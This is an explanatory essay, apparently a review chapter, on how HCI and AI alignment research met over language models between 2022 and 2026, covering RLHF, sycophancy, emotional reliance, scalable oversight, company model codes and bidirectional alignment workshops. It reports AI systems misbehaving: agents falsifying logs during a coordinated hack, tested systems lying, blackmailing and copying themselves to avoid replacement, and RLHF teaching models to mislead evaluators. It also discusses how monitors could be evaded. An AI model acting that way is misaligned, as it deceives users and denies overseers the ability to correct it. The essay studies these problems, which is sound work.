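Two later trials tested whether GPT-4 helped doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. A follow-up in 2025 tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone. Models have improved greatly since, so a doctor's review probably adds even less accuracy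 on written cases like these. Real patients are different because somebody has to examine them and decide which facts belong in the case.

Mathematicians have begun to divide the work differently. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The proof came in a form that the program Lean could check, so nobody had to read it to know that it was correct. A month later three computer scientists published a fast algorithm for finding the way to connect a network with the lowest total weight. According to Scott Aaronson's blog, they wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Human review can therefore still make a result understandable to other people even where a machine can check that it is correct, though few other jobs have a tool like Lean.

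A reviewer can be worth keeping even if they lower an AI system's average accuracy. Suppose the system makes one serious mistake in 1,000 decisions, costing $100,000, and the reviewer adds 30 small mistakes costing $100 each, or $3,000 in total. If the reviewer has a one in four chance of catching the serious mistake, the review saves $22,000 on average. But the one in four chance is an assumption, and as systems improve, the serious mistakes may become the ones people are least able to recognize.

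### Which arguments survive

Several human-centered arguments apply even if machines surpass people at most mental work. A hospital whose AI diagnoses better than its doctors is still accountable to the patients it harms. Shneiderman objected that a robot that clears an older person's table takes away something the person could do, and this objection applies equally to a robot that does the job perfectly. Siddarth and colleagues were already alarmed that about 150 employees directed a billion-dollar investment in one language model. Their argument about power becomes stronger if a machine can do most valuable work, because it would give its owners far more influence.

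The assumption that people will be able to judge the machine's work because they understand the task better no longer holds. Shneiderman's case for combining high automation with high human control depends on that assumption wherever users can't check the result just by looking at it, as a photographer can with a photo. Without it, designers have to show that a particular reviewer, using a particular display, catches a particular kind of mistake.

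The risk community's arguments also differ in whether they assume rapid progress. If AI improves gradually, governments can use the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues described, and developers can learn from small accidents before they face large ones. An emergency pause makes most sense if there won't be time for that. Supervising a system that is better than its supervisor is a problem at any pace, and so is training a system to win approval from people who can't see its mistakes. Slower progress would only give researchers more time to work on these problems.

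The speed of AI progress also affects how much HCI can contribute. In 18 months, a team could design an oversight display, recruit professionals to use it and publish the results. At the low end of METR's range, AI would advance in that time as much as it would have in about 20 months at the earlier pace. At the high end, it would make more than four years of progress, and the team would have tested its display on a system that nobody used any more.

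## Language models give both fields the same problems, 2022–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when human studies were struggling to keep up with AI, and the two fields finally had a system that both needed to study. HCI researchers could watch ordinary people use it for homework, computer code and marriage advice. It was also trained with RLHF, one of alignment researchers' own methods, so its faults gave them evidence about that method.

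### What annotators and users now decide

OpenAI had already used RLHF on GPT-3, a language model that continued text fluently but followed instructions poorly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the work. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. People preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

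The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and learns from the rankings through a formula:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that a person will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. OpenAI's contractors happened to agree with one another at about that rate. An HCI researcher would want to know why they disagreed the rest of the time. They might have been rushed, or misread the instructions, or wanted different things from a chatbot, but the formula treats all of these as noise. Bo and colleagues similarly complain that RLHF uses people as a training signal without studying them.

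Chatbots also changed what users had to do. In older software, a user picks an operation, such as deleting a word. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) points out that with a language model, the user describes the result and the system works out the steps. Licklider had noticed in 1960 that people instruct one another this way but had to give computers a list of steps. Anyone who typed a request into ChatGPT faced a small version of the King Midas problem, because they could easily leave out part of what they wanted.

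People were rather bad at writing prompts. For *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, a 2023 CHI paper, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched ten people without training in prompt design try to improve a chatbot that guides a cook through a recipe. Participants tended to draw conclusions from a single conversation instead of testing changes systematically, and they expected the chatbot to take instruction as a person would.

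### One request, three kinds of alignment

Terry and colleagues, most of them at Google, set out to connect the two literatures. The team, which included Martin Wattenberg, a founder of Google's PAIR group, started from the work of Donald Norman, a psychologist and design researcher. In the 1980s, Norman described two gulfs between a software user's goal and the machine. Crossing the gulf of execution means working out which commands will achieve the goal, and crossing the gulf of evaluation means working out what state the system is in.

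AI splits the first gulf into two problems, saying what one wants and controlling how the system does it. Terry and colleagues therefore divide alignment during use into three parts: specification alignment (what the AI should produce), process alignment (how it should produce it) and evaluation alignment (helping the user check and understand the result).

Their running example is the request "Write a TODO app". Suppose the manager of a small shop gives it to a coding agent.

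**Specification.** The agent replies that it will build a web page where a user can add and delete tasks. Reading this, the manager realizes that five employees need to share one list and adds that to the request. The agent should also correct the user when necessary, for example by saying that it doesn't know the programming language the manager asked for. Later versions of the paper call this two-way adjustment "bidirectional alignment".

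**Process.** The agent names the software libraries it will use and proposes storing the tasks with an outside cloud service. The manager refuses because some tasks include customers' names. Another user might ask to write part of the code to learn, even though the agent would be quicker, a choice in keeping with Mike Cooley's argument that technology should support people's skills rather than replace them.

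**Evaluation.** The agent writes several hundred lines of code and runs the app in an isolated test environment. The manager adds a task on one computer and sees it appear on another. This confirms that the requested feature works, but it wouldn't reveal that anyone who guesses the web address can read the customers' names. To find that out, the manager needs to understand what the agent built, perhaps from a plain-language explanation or a diagram of where the data goes.

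These steps don't have to come in order. For code, letting the agent write something and then fixing it is often faster. But Terry and colleagues say users should be able to confirm the specification in advance when an action is costly, unsafe or irreversible. Summer Yue did so when she told her agent to wait, but the agreement must still hold when the agent acts.

Process alignment is the hardest of the three to achieve, because a neural network's workings are mostly unintelligible. One solution, which Terry and colleagues call a surrogate process, is a simpler version of the process that the user can read and change. They describe a spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues that writes code, translates it into readable steps, lets the user edit the steps, and then writes new code from them. Participants in Liu's user study found the steps helpful for understanding and debugging. The user can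 rely on the translation from code to steps because it follows fixed rules, whereas a chatbot's own description of what it did isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

Alignment researchers will notice that Terry and colleagues' framework explicitly sets aside AI safety and deceptive AI, and mostly considers one user with one system. An incident in 2026 shows why these omissions matter. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, describes how about 1,200 AI agents, told only to maximize their score on a benchmark, coordinated a hacking attack through more than 70,000 messages. The agents falsified their command transcripts and edited their action logs, so a display of their process would have shown a supervisor the false records.

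Still, Terry and colleagues accept one of the risk community's main premises. They say that for sufficiently advanced AI it may be theoretically impossible to bridge any of their gulfs completely, whereas Norman expected good design to bridge his. They give the example of a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years checking the proof and could not certify it.

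The paper reports no experiment. It applies the three terms to existing products. This shows that designers can use the terms to describe an interface, but not that users do better when the interface is well aligned. Its influence has been mostly conceptual. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) uses the three terms to argue that tests of a model's answers miss failures in use, since a truthful model can still leave people unable to check what it tells them. *SPEAR* (2026), a position paper on agents, keeps all three terms and defines alignment as a continuing process that also has to maintain "appropriate agency, and calibrated reliance".

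Calibrated reliance means trusting a system as much as it deserves, and tools meant to help people evaluate a system can make their reliance less calibrated. Bo and colleagues write that researchers on explainable AI assumed people would work better with a model if they could see its reasons. Experiments later found that explanations can make people rely on a model too much and make worse decisions. The shop manager's reassuring diagram would need to be tested for the same effects.

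### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, publicly embarrassed OpenAI in 2025. On April 25 the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

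For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If training adds the ratings with weight *w*, the totals are 0.8 + 0.6*w* and 0.6 + 0.9*w*. Once *w* exceeds two-thirds, the flattering answer scores higher and training favors it, even though no one at the company decided that it should.

OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had given good results. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on those results and released it. An HCI researcher would have treated the testers' unease as a finding to follow up, while an alignment researcher would have recognized the problem as reward hacking.

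Experiments have since measured how sycophancy affects people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was more likely to challenge them. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

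These effects are sizable for a single conversation, but they concern what people said they would do, and someone who felt vindicated after a chat might still apologize later.

Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern in politics. Their 2025 paper, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot more and considered it unbiased.

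The most useful result for developers is that one-sided facts changed people's views, while validation made the chats enjoyable. A company that removed only the validation would make its chatbot less pleasant but leave most of the political effect in place. Users can't be expected to report the problem, because they thought the chatbot was fair. The experiments measured attitudes after short chats, so they don't show how long the change lasts or whether it grows with daily use.

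Both studies show a problem with training on immediate approval, because people gave good ratings to the answers that distorted their judgment. Better labels or a clearer rating screen won't fix this by themselves. Researchers also have to find out what happens to users after they close the chat.

### Emotional reliance

Longer trials have begun to do that. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Pattie Maes, who had defended software agents against Shneiderman in 1997, was one of the researchers. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages.

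At first the voices seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to lower emotional dependence. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, and this finding attracted the most attention.

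That last finding is only a correlation. The researchers assigned each person's voice and topic at random, but people decided how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to controlling the dose in their 2025 paper, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, which reports randomized trials with 3,532 people. A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The technique comes from research on the inner workings of models. Kirk and colleagues used it to adjust how strongly the model sought a relationship with people as they used it.

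Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less, but became more attached to them and more interested in future AI companionship. Moderately relationship-seeking models were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, presumably because very eager ones put people off. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health.

The gap between enjoying a chatbot and wanting more of it is a problem for anyone who measures success by whether users come back. It is also a problem for Stuart Russell's third principle, that machines should learn human preferences from behavior. A machine that learned from continued use might conclude that the chatbot was serving these people well. The trials have the opposite weakness to a survey of real companion-app users, because researchers assigned people to a chatbot they hadn't sought out, and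 people who do seek one out may respond differently.

### Can people still check the work?

Besides using AI, people also judge it, both in training and at work, and experiments on these judgments bear directly on scalable oversight.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Some answers came from a model before RLHF and others from the same model afterward. RLHF made the model better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 18 points for programming. After RLHF, some incorrect programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

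Alignment researchers had feared this would happen when a system learns from a fallible reviewer. The time limit probably made it worse, though paid annotators and busy professionals are often short of time too. The shop manager who tries two buttons and approves the app is in much the same position as Wen's evaluators.

More recent evidence on debate is somewhat encouraging. Irving and Askell worried in 2019 that judges who enjoy having their prejudices confirmed would reward flattery. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, published in 2025, Rahman and colleagues recruited judges with either mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Each judge assessed factual claims with either one AI adviser or two arguing opposite sides. Debate improved accuracy by 4 to 10 percent over the single adviser. On COVID-19, the gain was 15.2 percent for judges with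 mainstream beliefs and 4.7 percent for skeptics who had started out wrong.

So strong prior beliefs made debate less effective but not useless. The researchers needed claims with established answers in order to score the judges, and a determined judge could have looked those answers up. The study therefore did not test whether debate helps people supervise an AI system on questions that no human expert can answer.

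Terry and colleagues saw a chance for the two fields to share such methods. They argued that a system trained by debate should also produce output that its users can judge more easily. They said the same of recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help a person evaluate a long piece of work one aspect at a time, for example by summarizing each character's story in a novel. Wen's results suggest that developers have to test whether the training makes people better judges or only easier to satisfy.

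### What two companies ask of their models

By 2026, companies were writing both sets of concerns into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January and uses it in training. Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on September 14. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

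Anthropic's constitution for Claude mostly gives reasons rather than rules. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current stage of AI development. Claude may object openly to an instruction, but it shouldn't resist correction through lies or sabotage. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without detecting them. This resembles the off-switch game's argument for a machine that is uncertain about its objective, but Anthropic doesn't want Claude's acceptance of oversight to depend on Claude being persuaded.

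The same document tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to depend on it against their own interests. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while caring whether they have other support in their life.

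That is a better standard than whether the user returns, and Kirk's trials show why the two can differ. It is also much harder to check. Anthropic can read a conversation and judge whether Claude was flattering, but someone has to ask people later to find out what they endorse on reflection.

Microsoft's draft puts more weight on firm limits. Its core idea, as Gibson (2026) summarizes it in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, is that people matter more than AI and that AI must always serve them. Neither users nor the businesses that deploy a model can override the code's red lines, which include helping with cyberattacks and using deception to evade human oversight. A model must stay within the task it receives, make its reasoning visible, and impose limits at least as strict as its own on any agents to which it delegates work. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI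 Under Human Control* (2026) adds that models would have to communicate in ways people can understand and treat any violation of the code as a failure, even if the violation helped them finish the job.

| | Anthropic's constitution | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|
| Correction and shutdown | Claude may object but must not undermine oversight | The model must not resist |
| Unclear situations | Claude uses judgment, guided by the reasons given | The model keeps to the bounds of its task |
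| Protecting the user | No flattery, and no reliance the user wouldn't endorse | No deception, and visible reasoning |
| Status in late 2026 | In use for training | Due to guide models from 2027, after revision |

An HCI researcher would recognize several of the demands in Microsoft's new code from the company's 2019 guidelines. The 2019 team had left out principles that developers would have to build into a model, but the new code consists largely of such principles.

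The companies disagree about human-like behavior. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, criticized Anthropic's constitution two days after his company released its draft. He objects to Anthropic telling Claude that its moral status is uncertain and training it to "embrace certain human-like qualities". Suleyman argues that Claude's remarks about its inner life are not evidence that it has one, since Anthropic trained it on a text that discusses the question. He also fears that people could not control a system that believed it had rights.

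He is right that such remarks are weak evidence, but that doesn't establish his claim that AIs are not conscious, and he grants that the science of consciousness is unsettled. He is also criticizing a competitor. His concern about users has independent support, because participants in Kirk's trials came to see relationship-seeking models as more like a friend than a tool. Alignment researchers could separately test whether a model that Anthropic trained this way is harder to correct.

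### Joint work or parallel work?

A few of these projects were close collaborations. In Fang's trial, an HCI laboratory worked with the company whose chatbot it studied. Kirk's trial needed both a tool for altering models and a month of human data. Terry and colleagues thank Geoffrey Irving, one of the alignment researchers who had asked for help in 2019, for discussing their paper with them.

Most of the rest is parallel work on the same systems. Psychologists and computer scientists measured sycophancy after companies had released the models. Alignment researchers ran the studies of human judges, and Bo and colleagues observe that scalable oversight research tends to treat its participants as parts of an evaluation pipeline. Such studies report how often judges were right but rarely what they were looking at when they made mistakes, which a designer would need to know to build a better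 display.

The two company documents bring the two fields' concerns together in writing and give researchers in both something specific to test. To study sycophancy, a team could train one version of a model on the ratings people give right after a conversation about a conflict, and another on the ratings they give a week later, once they know whether they apologized and how it went. The team could then test both versions with new people who have real conflicts. Alignment researchers know how to do the training, and HCI researchers know how to follow several hundred people for a week and ask them useful questions.

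## Bidirectional alignment reviews and workshops, 2024–2026

In June 2024 a team of 24 researchers proposed the name "bidirectional human-AI alignment" for work that studies a model and its users together. Hua Shen, then at the University of Michigan, led the team. Its members included Michael Terry and Meredith Ringel Morris, who had both worked on the 2023 paper about specification, process and evaluation alignment. *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), the version of the team's paper that NeurIPS later published, argues that the lack of a shared understanding of "alignment" holds back both progress and collaboration between disciplines.

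Their definition has two directions. Aligning AI with humans means using what people specify to train, steer and customize AI. Aligning humans with AI means helping people understand AI, criticize it, work with it and adapt to it. Alignment researchers had long worked on the first direction and HCI researchers on the second, though few HCI researchers called it alignment.

### How the team chose 411 papers

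The team based its framework on a systematic review, which selects papers by stated rules instead of by what the reviewers happen to know. It had four steps:

1. Collect 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024, nearly all from conferences on HCI (CHI, CSCW, UIST and IUI), language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and machine learning (ICLR and NeurIPS).
2. Search titles and abstracts for keywords in 12 groups, such as "alignment", "value", "trust", "feedback" and "explain". This left 2,136 papers.
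3. Keep papers that might answer at least one of six questions, for example how researchers had measured human values or adapted AI to different groups. This left 411.
4. Label each paper by what it studied. Thirteen researchers did the labeling.

Shen and colleagues say that in the second step they kept papers containing at least one keyword, but their list includes "model", "agent" and "evaluate", which appear in most machine-learning abstracts. A rule that loose could hardly have removed 94 percent of the collection. They probably required some combination of keywords, and nobody can repeat the search without knowing which one.

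The review focused on language models that handle text. It excluded games, physical robots, self-driving cars, voice assistants, research on models' internal representations and most work on languages other than English. Some of these exclusions removed work that already connected the two communities. The *Overcooked* experiment from Stuart Russell's center, which tested AI agents with human partners, appeared at NeurIPS within the review's dates, but the exclusion of games would have been enough to rule it out.

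Other choices also made the review less likely to include alignment research. The team left out workshop papers and did not search web forums. It added some preprints and other papers that it found through related work, but a post on the Alignment Forum had little chance of being included. The keywords did not include "safety", "oversight", "deception" or "risk".

### Four questions

Shen and colleagues organized the papers under four questions, two for each direction. One study from their references illustrates each:

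1. Which human values do researchers study, and how do people specify them? Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers with American opinion polls.
2. How can developers build those values into AI? Rafailov and colleagues (2023) trained a language model directly on people's choices between answers, without the separate reward model that RLHF uses.
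3. How do people learn to understand and criticize AI? Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce people's overreliance on AI, although other experiments had found the opposite.
4. How do people and society change in response to AI? Shin and colleagues (2023) studied professional Go players and found that superhuman AI can improve human decisions by encouraging novel ones. Tom Griffiths, a founding investigator at Russell's center, was one of them.

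Shen and colleagues describe the first direction as the perspective of machine learning and language processing, and the second as that of HCI and social science. The framework therefore keeps the existing division of labor and gives both halves the same name. The team also divided its own work this way, with an HCI group and a language processing and machine learning group each labeling the papers it knew best, and only Shen labeling all of them.

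For the first question, the team adapted a list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who had grouped values such as security, achievement and benevolence into a system meant to apply across cultures. They added a category for what people want from AI tools, including usability and transparency, bringing the total to 69 values. The team found no papers on some of these values, including humility, family security and protecting the environment.

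Obedience also had none, which is odd for a review of alignment, given how much attention the field has paid to whether people can switch an AI off. The most likely explanation is that the search missed the researchers who work on that question.

### What the gaps show

The review's most useful finding is that the two fields collect feedback differently. Machine-learning researchers mostly ask for ratings, rankings or written comments while training a model. HCI researchers use a wider range of signals, such as sketches and locations, and usually collect them while people are using a system. Researchers in each field could use the feedback the other collects, though they want it for different reasons. If someone deletes a paragraph that an AI assistant wrote and types a new one, a machine-learning researcher could treat the two paragraphs as a comparison and train on it, while an HCI researcher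 would ask why the person deleted the first.

Shen and colleagues also counted how many papers addressed each part of their framework. They found few papers on implicit feedback (inferring what people want from what they do), AI literacy, or auditing AI for a range of ethical values. Automatic evaluation was much more common than evaluation with people.

These gaps partly reflect where the team looked, so a subject that was rare in this collection may be common elsewhere. AI ethics researchers publish many audits at FAccT and AIES, but the team used those conferences mainly to add missing categories. The review also excluded research on robots and games, which Russell's colleagues used to study implicit feedback, the basis of his third principle. Much research on AI literacy presumably appears in education journals.

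The labels are another source of doubt. Two people labeled each paper independently, and their agreement was 0.78. Unlike kappa, this figure isn't corrected for chance. If a category applies to one paper in ten, two people who assigned it at random at that rate would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The figure is therefore weak evidence that the labels are good, though it doesn't show that they are bad, since it may combine common and rare categories.

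Shen and colleagues also found that most studies of collaboration cast the AI as an assistant less capable than its user. This was a fair description of most language models in 2023, but it means the collection offers little guidance for supervising a system more capable than oneself. They recognized this and called for research on how people can check work they could not have done themselves, which alignment researchers call scalable oversight.

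### A page on dangerous AI

Shen and colleagues devote about a page to the risk community's concerns, mainly in the last of the review's three challenges for future research. There they warn that advanced AI might seek power or deliberately mislead people. They recommend ways to halt or redirect a system, training exercises for the people who supervise it, and dashboards that raise an alert when something looks wrong. For large deployments, they suggest automated monitors that learn an AI system's normal behavior and flag any departure from it.

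An alignment researcher would find this list sensible but incomplete. A monitor that learns what is normal for a system won't flag misbehavior that has been consistent from the start. Shen and colleagues also don't explain what would keep a capable system from learning which actions set off the alert. They suggest comparing a model's statements with its internal activity, but their review excluded research on models' internal representations, so it couldn't assess how well this works.

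The makeup of the team may explain the review's emphasis. Half of its 24 members were at the University of Michigan and five were at Google, with the rest at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Microsoft. None listed Russell's center or an independent AI safety organization as an affiliation. The NSF partly funded the work. Bringing HCI together with natural language processing and machine learning was a real achievement, but those fields were already closer to each other than any of them was to the people worried about AI catastrophe.

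### Two conferences in one week

The team took its framework to both fields in April 2025. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) proposed a special interest group at CHI, a type of informal discussion session, to set research goals and give the fields a shared platform. More than 100 people filled the room at the conference, which ran from April 26 to May 1 in Yokohama, Japan. The team also held a workshop on April 28 at the machine-learning conference ICLR in Singapore.

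The two conferences overlapped and were held in different countries, so no one could attend both in full. The organizers were the main link between them, since ten of the 11 people who organized the CHI session also helped organize the Singapore workshop. In *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave the workshop a more technical program than the CHI session, with reinforcement learning and scalable ways to align a model after its initial training. Been Kim, who studies how to interpret models, gave the first keynote, and Dan Bohus, who works on systems that converse with people in physical settings, gave the fifth. The workshop received more than 100 submissions.

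ICLR hosted a second workshop on almost the same idea the day before. ICLR (2025) describes its subject as "human-AI coevolution", the feedback loops between people and AI as they keep adapting to each other, in settings from a single partnership to hospitals and criminal courts. Diyi Yang of Stanford helped organize both workshops. Alignment researchers from Berkeley took part in the coevolution workshop, although it did not have "alignment" in its name. *ICLR 2025 Workshop on Human-AI Coevolution* (Anthis, Asmar and colleagues, 2025) lists Russell and Anca Dragan among one talk's eight authors.

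### The NeurIPS tutorial

The most serious attempt to bring both communities together was *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon, et al., 2025), a tutorial at NeurIPS in San Diego on December 2, 2025. It ran for two and a half hours, with four speakers and a panel. The speakers included Mitchell Gordon, who worked at both MIT and OpenAI, Adam Kalai of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the open letters on pausing AI and banning superintelligence. Hannah Rose Kirk of Britain's AI Security Institute, who had led the trials of relationship-seeking chatbots, joined the panel.

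Gordon's talk contained the best example of an HCI idea changing how a model learns. Developers who want software to detect toxic comments usually ask several people to label each one and train on the majority's answer. The minority's opinion then disappears, as it can in RLHF. Gordon and colleagues proposed an alternative called jury learning at CHI in 2022:

1. The developer chooses the makeup of a jury of, say, 12 people, for instance by age or politics.
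2. The software picks people who fit from among those who labeled the training data.
3. A model predicts how each of them would judge a new comment.
4. The software repeats this with other randomly chosen juries of the same makeup and reports the median verdict.

When Gordon's participants designed their own juries, the results differed from an ordinary classifier's in 14 percent of cases, most often on divisive subjects such as racism. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better, since people disagree on these questions. The jurors' votes are also predictions, not the judgments of people who have read the comment. Somebody still has to choose the jury. Gordon answered that every dataset already has a hidden jury, and that developers should make it visible and give the people affected a say in it.

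Gordon then described similar work at OpenAI on its Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI asked members of the public to rank possible answers and explain their rankings, then looked for the largest gaps between their views and the document. In one version, an AI model proposed changes and kept those that improved agreement with the public. In the other, a researcher read the responses, drafted changes, and used a model to check whether people's explanations supported them. Gordon listed the small sample and questions about the project's legitimacy as limitations. Still, a method for handling disagreement presented at an HCI conference had reached a company that trains leading models, because Gordon worked on both projects.

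Kalai proposed changing how tests are scored. Most tests give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20 percent sure therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing, and companies that compete on test scores end up with models that make things up. Kalai suggested giving partial credit for "I don't know" and telling the model how much. If the credit is a quarter of a point, guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 25 percent sure. Microsoft had asked in its 2019 guidelines for products to show how often they may be wrong, and Kalai's proposal is a way to train a model that could do so.

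Kalai also warned that some harmful outputs may be impossible to detect. A program could contain a security hole that looks harmless to any inspector, even a superintelligent one. Kalai still wanted people to stay involved, but if this is right, some harms will not show up on any dashboard, and people need to prevent them before the system produces anything.

Bengio proposed a way to prevent AI systems from causing deliberate harm. He showed cases in which AI systems under test had lied, blackmailed people or copied themselves to avoid replacement, and argued that deliberate harm requires both ability and intention. Future systems will certainly have the ability, so he wants to build a system without intentions. His "Scientist AI" would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its training data would distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that it learned about the world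 without learning to want what people want. Developers could then place it between an ordinary agent and the world, where it would estimate each proposed action's chance of causing harm and block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit.

The hard part is ensuring that the predictor has no goals of its own. Bengio measures agency by how unlikely a system would be to reach its goal by luck. If each of *N* coordinated actions has a chance *q* of being right, the chance of getting all of them right is *q*^*N*. For a game of Go, with *N* about 100 and *q* about 0.01, this is 10^−200, or about 664 bits of agency. Harming many people against their will would take far more coordinated actions, so predictors capable of it are extremely rare among all possible predictors.

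Rarity alone is little comfort because training is a search that can find very rare things, as Bengio acknowledged. The calculation therefore helps the argument only if training a system solely to fit past data, and never on the consequences of its predictions, does not search for agency at all.

Even if it holds, somebody has to choose the guardrail's risk limit. A guardrail that estimates a 2 percent risk of harm from deleting 200 emails will block the deletion under a 1 percent limit and allow it under a 3 percent limit. Users who find the limit too strict may switch the guardrail off. Bengio's slides left this part of his plan open, and HCI researchers could help with it.

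Shen and colleagues gave Bengio 20 of the 120 minutes before the panel and put his talk in a separate part of the outline, "AI Safety & Extreme Risks", after the parts on values, methods and evaluation. This resembled the separate tracks at the IASEAI conference, except that one audience could attend every part.

### Barcelona, 2026

CHI 2026, held in Barcelona in April, included a full workshop on bidirectional alignment. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) justified the workshop in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* by saying that HCI's voice had been "notably absent" from three alignment workshops at machine-learning conferences in 2024. They planned a three-hour session for 30 to 50 people.

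The first scheduled keynote speaker was Lama Ahmad, who studies the risks and social impacts of AI on OpenAI's Safety Systems team. Ahmad had worked with the MIT Media Lab on the four-week trial of ChatGPT users and helped organize the workshop. The second was Elizabeth Churchill, an HCI researcher whom Shen's team had thanked for discussing the original review.

After the first keynote and some short talks, participants were to spend 35 minutes in groups mapping problems and possible solutions. Later they would have half an hour to outline papers together. That isn't enough time to design an experiment, and the proposal does not mention money for one. Shen and colleagues hoped some outlines would grow into full papers, and they planned to publish a report and proceedings.

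The workshop's four themes were values, interfaces, evaluation, and how people and AI change together over time, with no mention of loss of control or catastrophic risk. The organizers came from universities, Google and OpenAI, and none came from an independent safety laboratory. They also planned a separate workshop for machine-learning researchers, so each field would continue to meet at its own conference. A shared Slack channel of more than 250 people was meant to connect the two.

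CHI's published list of workshops in Barcelona also includes one on using human expertise in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. Alignment researchers do this regularly, so that workshop may have been more useful to them than one with "alignment" in its title.

Shen and colleagues cite submissions, attendance and requests for materials as evidence of success. These show strong demand for somewhere to discuss the subject, but can't establish whether an alignment researcher and an HCI researcher who met there went on to run a study that neither would have run alone.

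### Who should adapt to whom?

The obvious objection to the framework is that "aligning humans to AI" sounds like an excuse for bad design. A company could train customers to use a confusing product and call the result alignment. Mike Cooley made a similar complaint in 1980, when he objected that factories were fitting workers to machines.

Shen and colleagues can point to their definition, which puts understanding and criticizing AI before adapting to it. They want people to be able to spot a dangerous strategy and intervene. They also include adjusting one's trust to a system's record, so a person who learns to rely less on a poor system has adapted in their sense. They have also changed their wording, from aligning humans "to" AI in the review's framework to aligning them "with" AI in the NeurIPS abstract and the tutorial. "With" sounds less like an order, but the definition is essentially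 the same, and the tutorial still lists a goal to "Adapt humans and society to the latest AI advancements", which takes the advances as given.

Human adaptation can be useful. Engelbart expected people to learn new methods along with new machines, and a doctor who knows that an AI system is unreliable on rare diseases will use it better. But the framework has no rule for deciding which side should change. After Summer Yue's accident, teaching users the one word that stopped the agent would have aligned people with the agent. OpenClaw instead aligned the agent with people by making it accept phrases like hers. Both approaches fit the definition, but the second is clearly better for someone in a panic.

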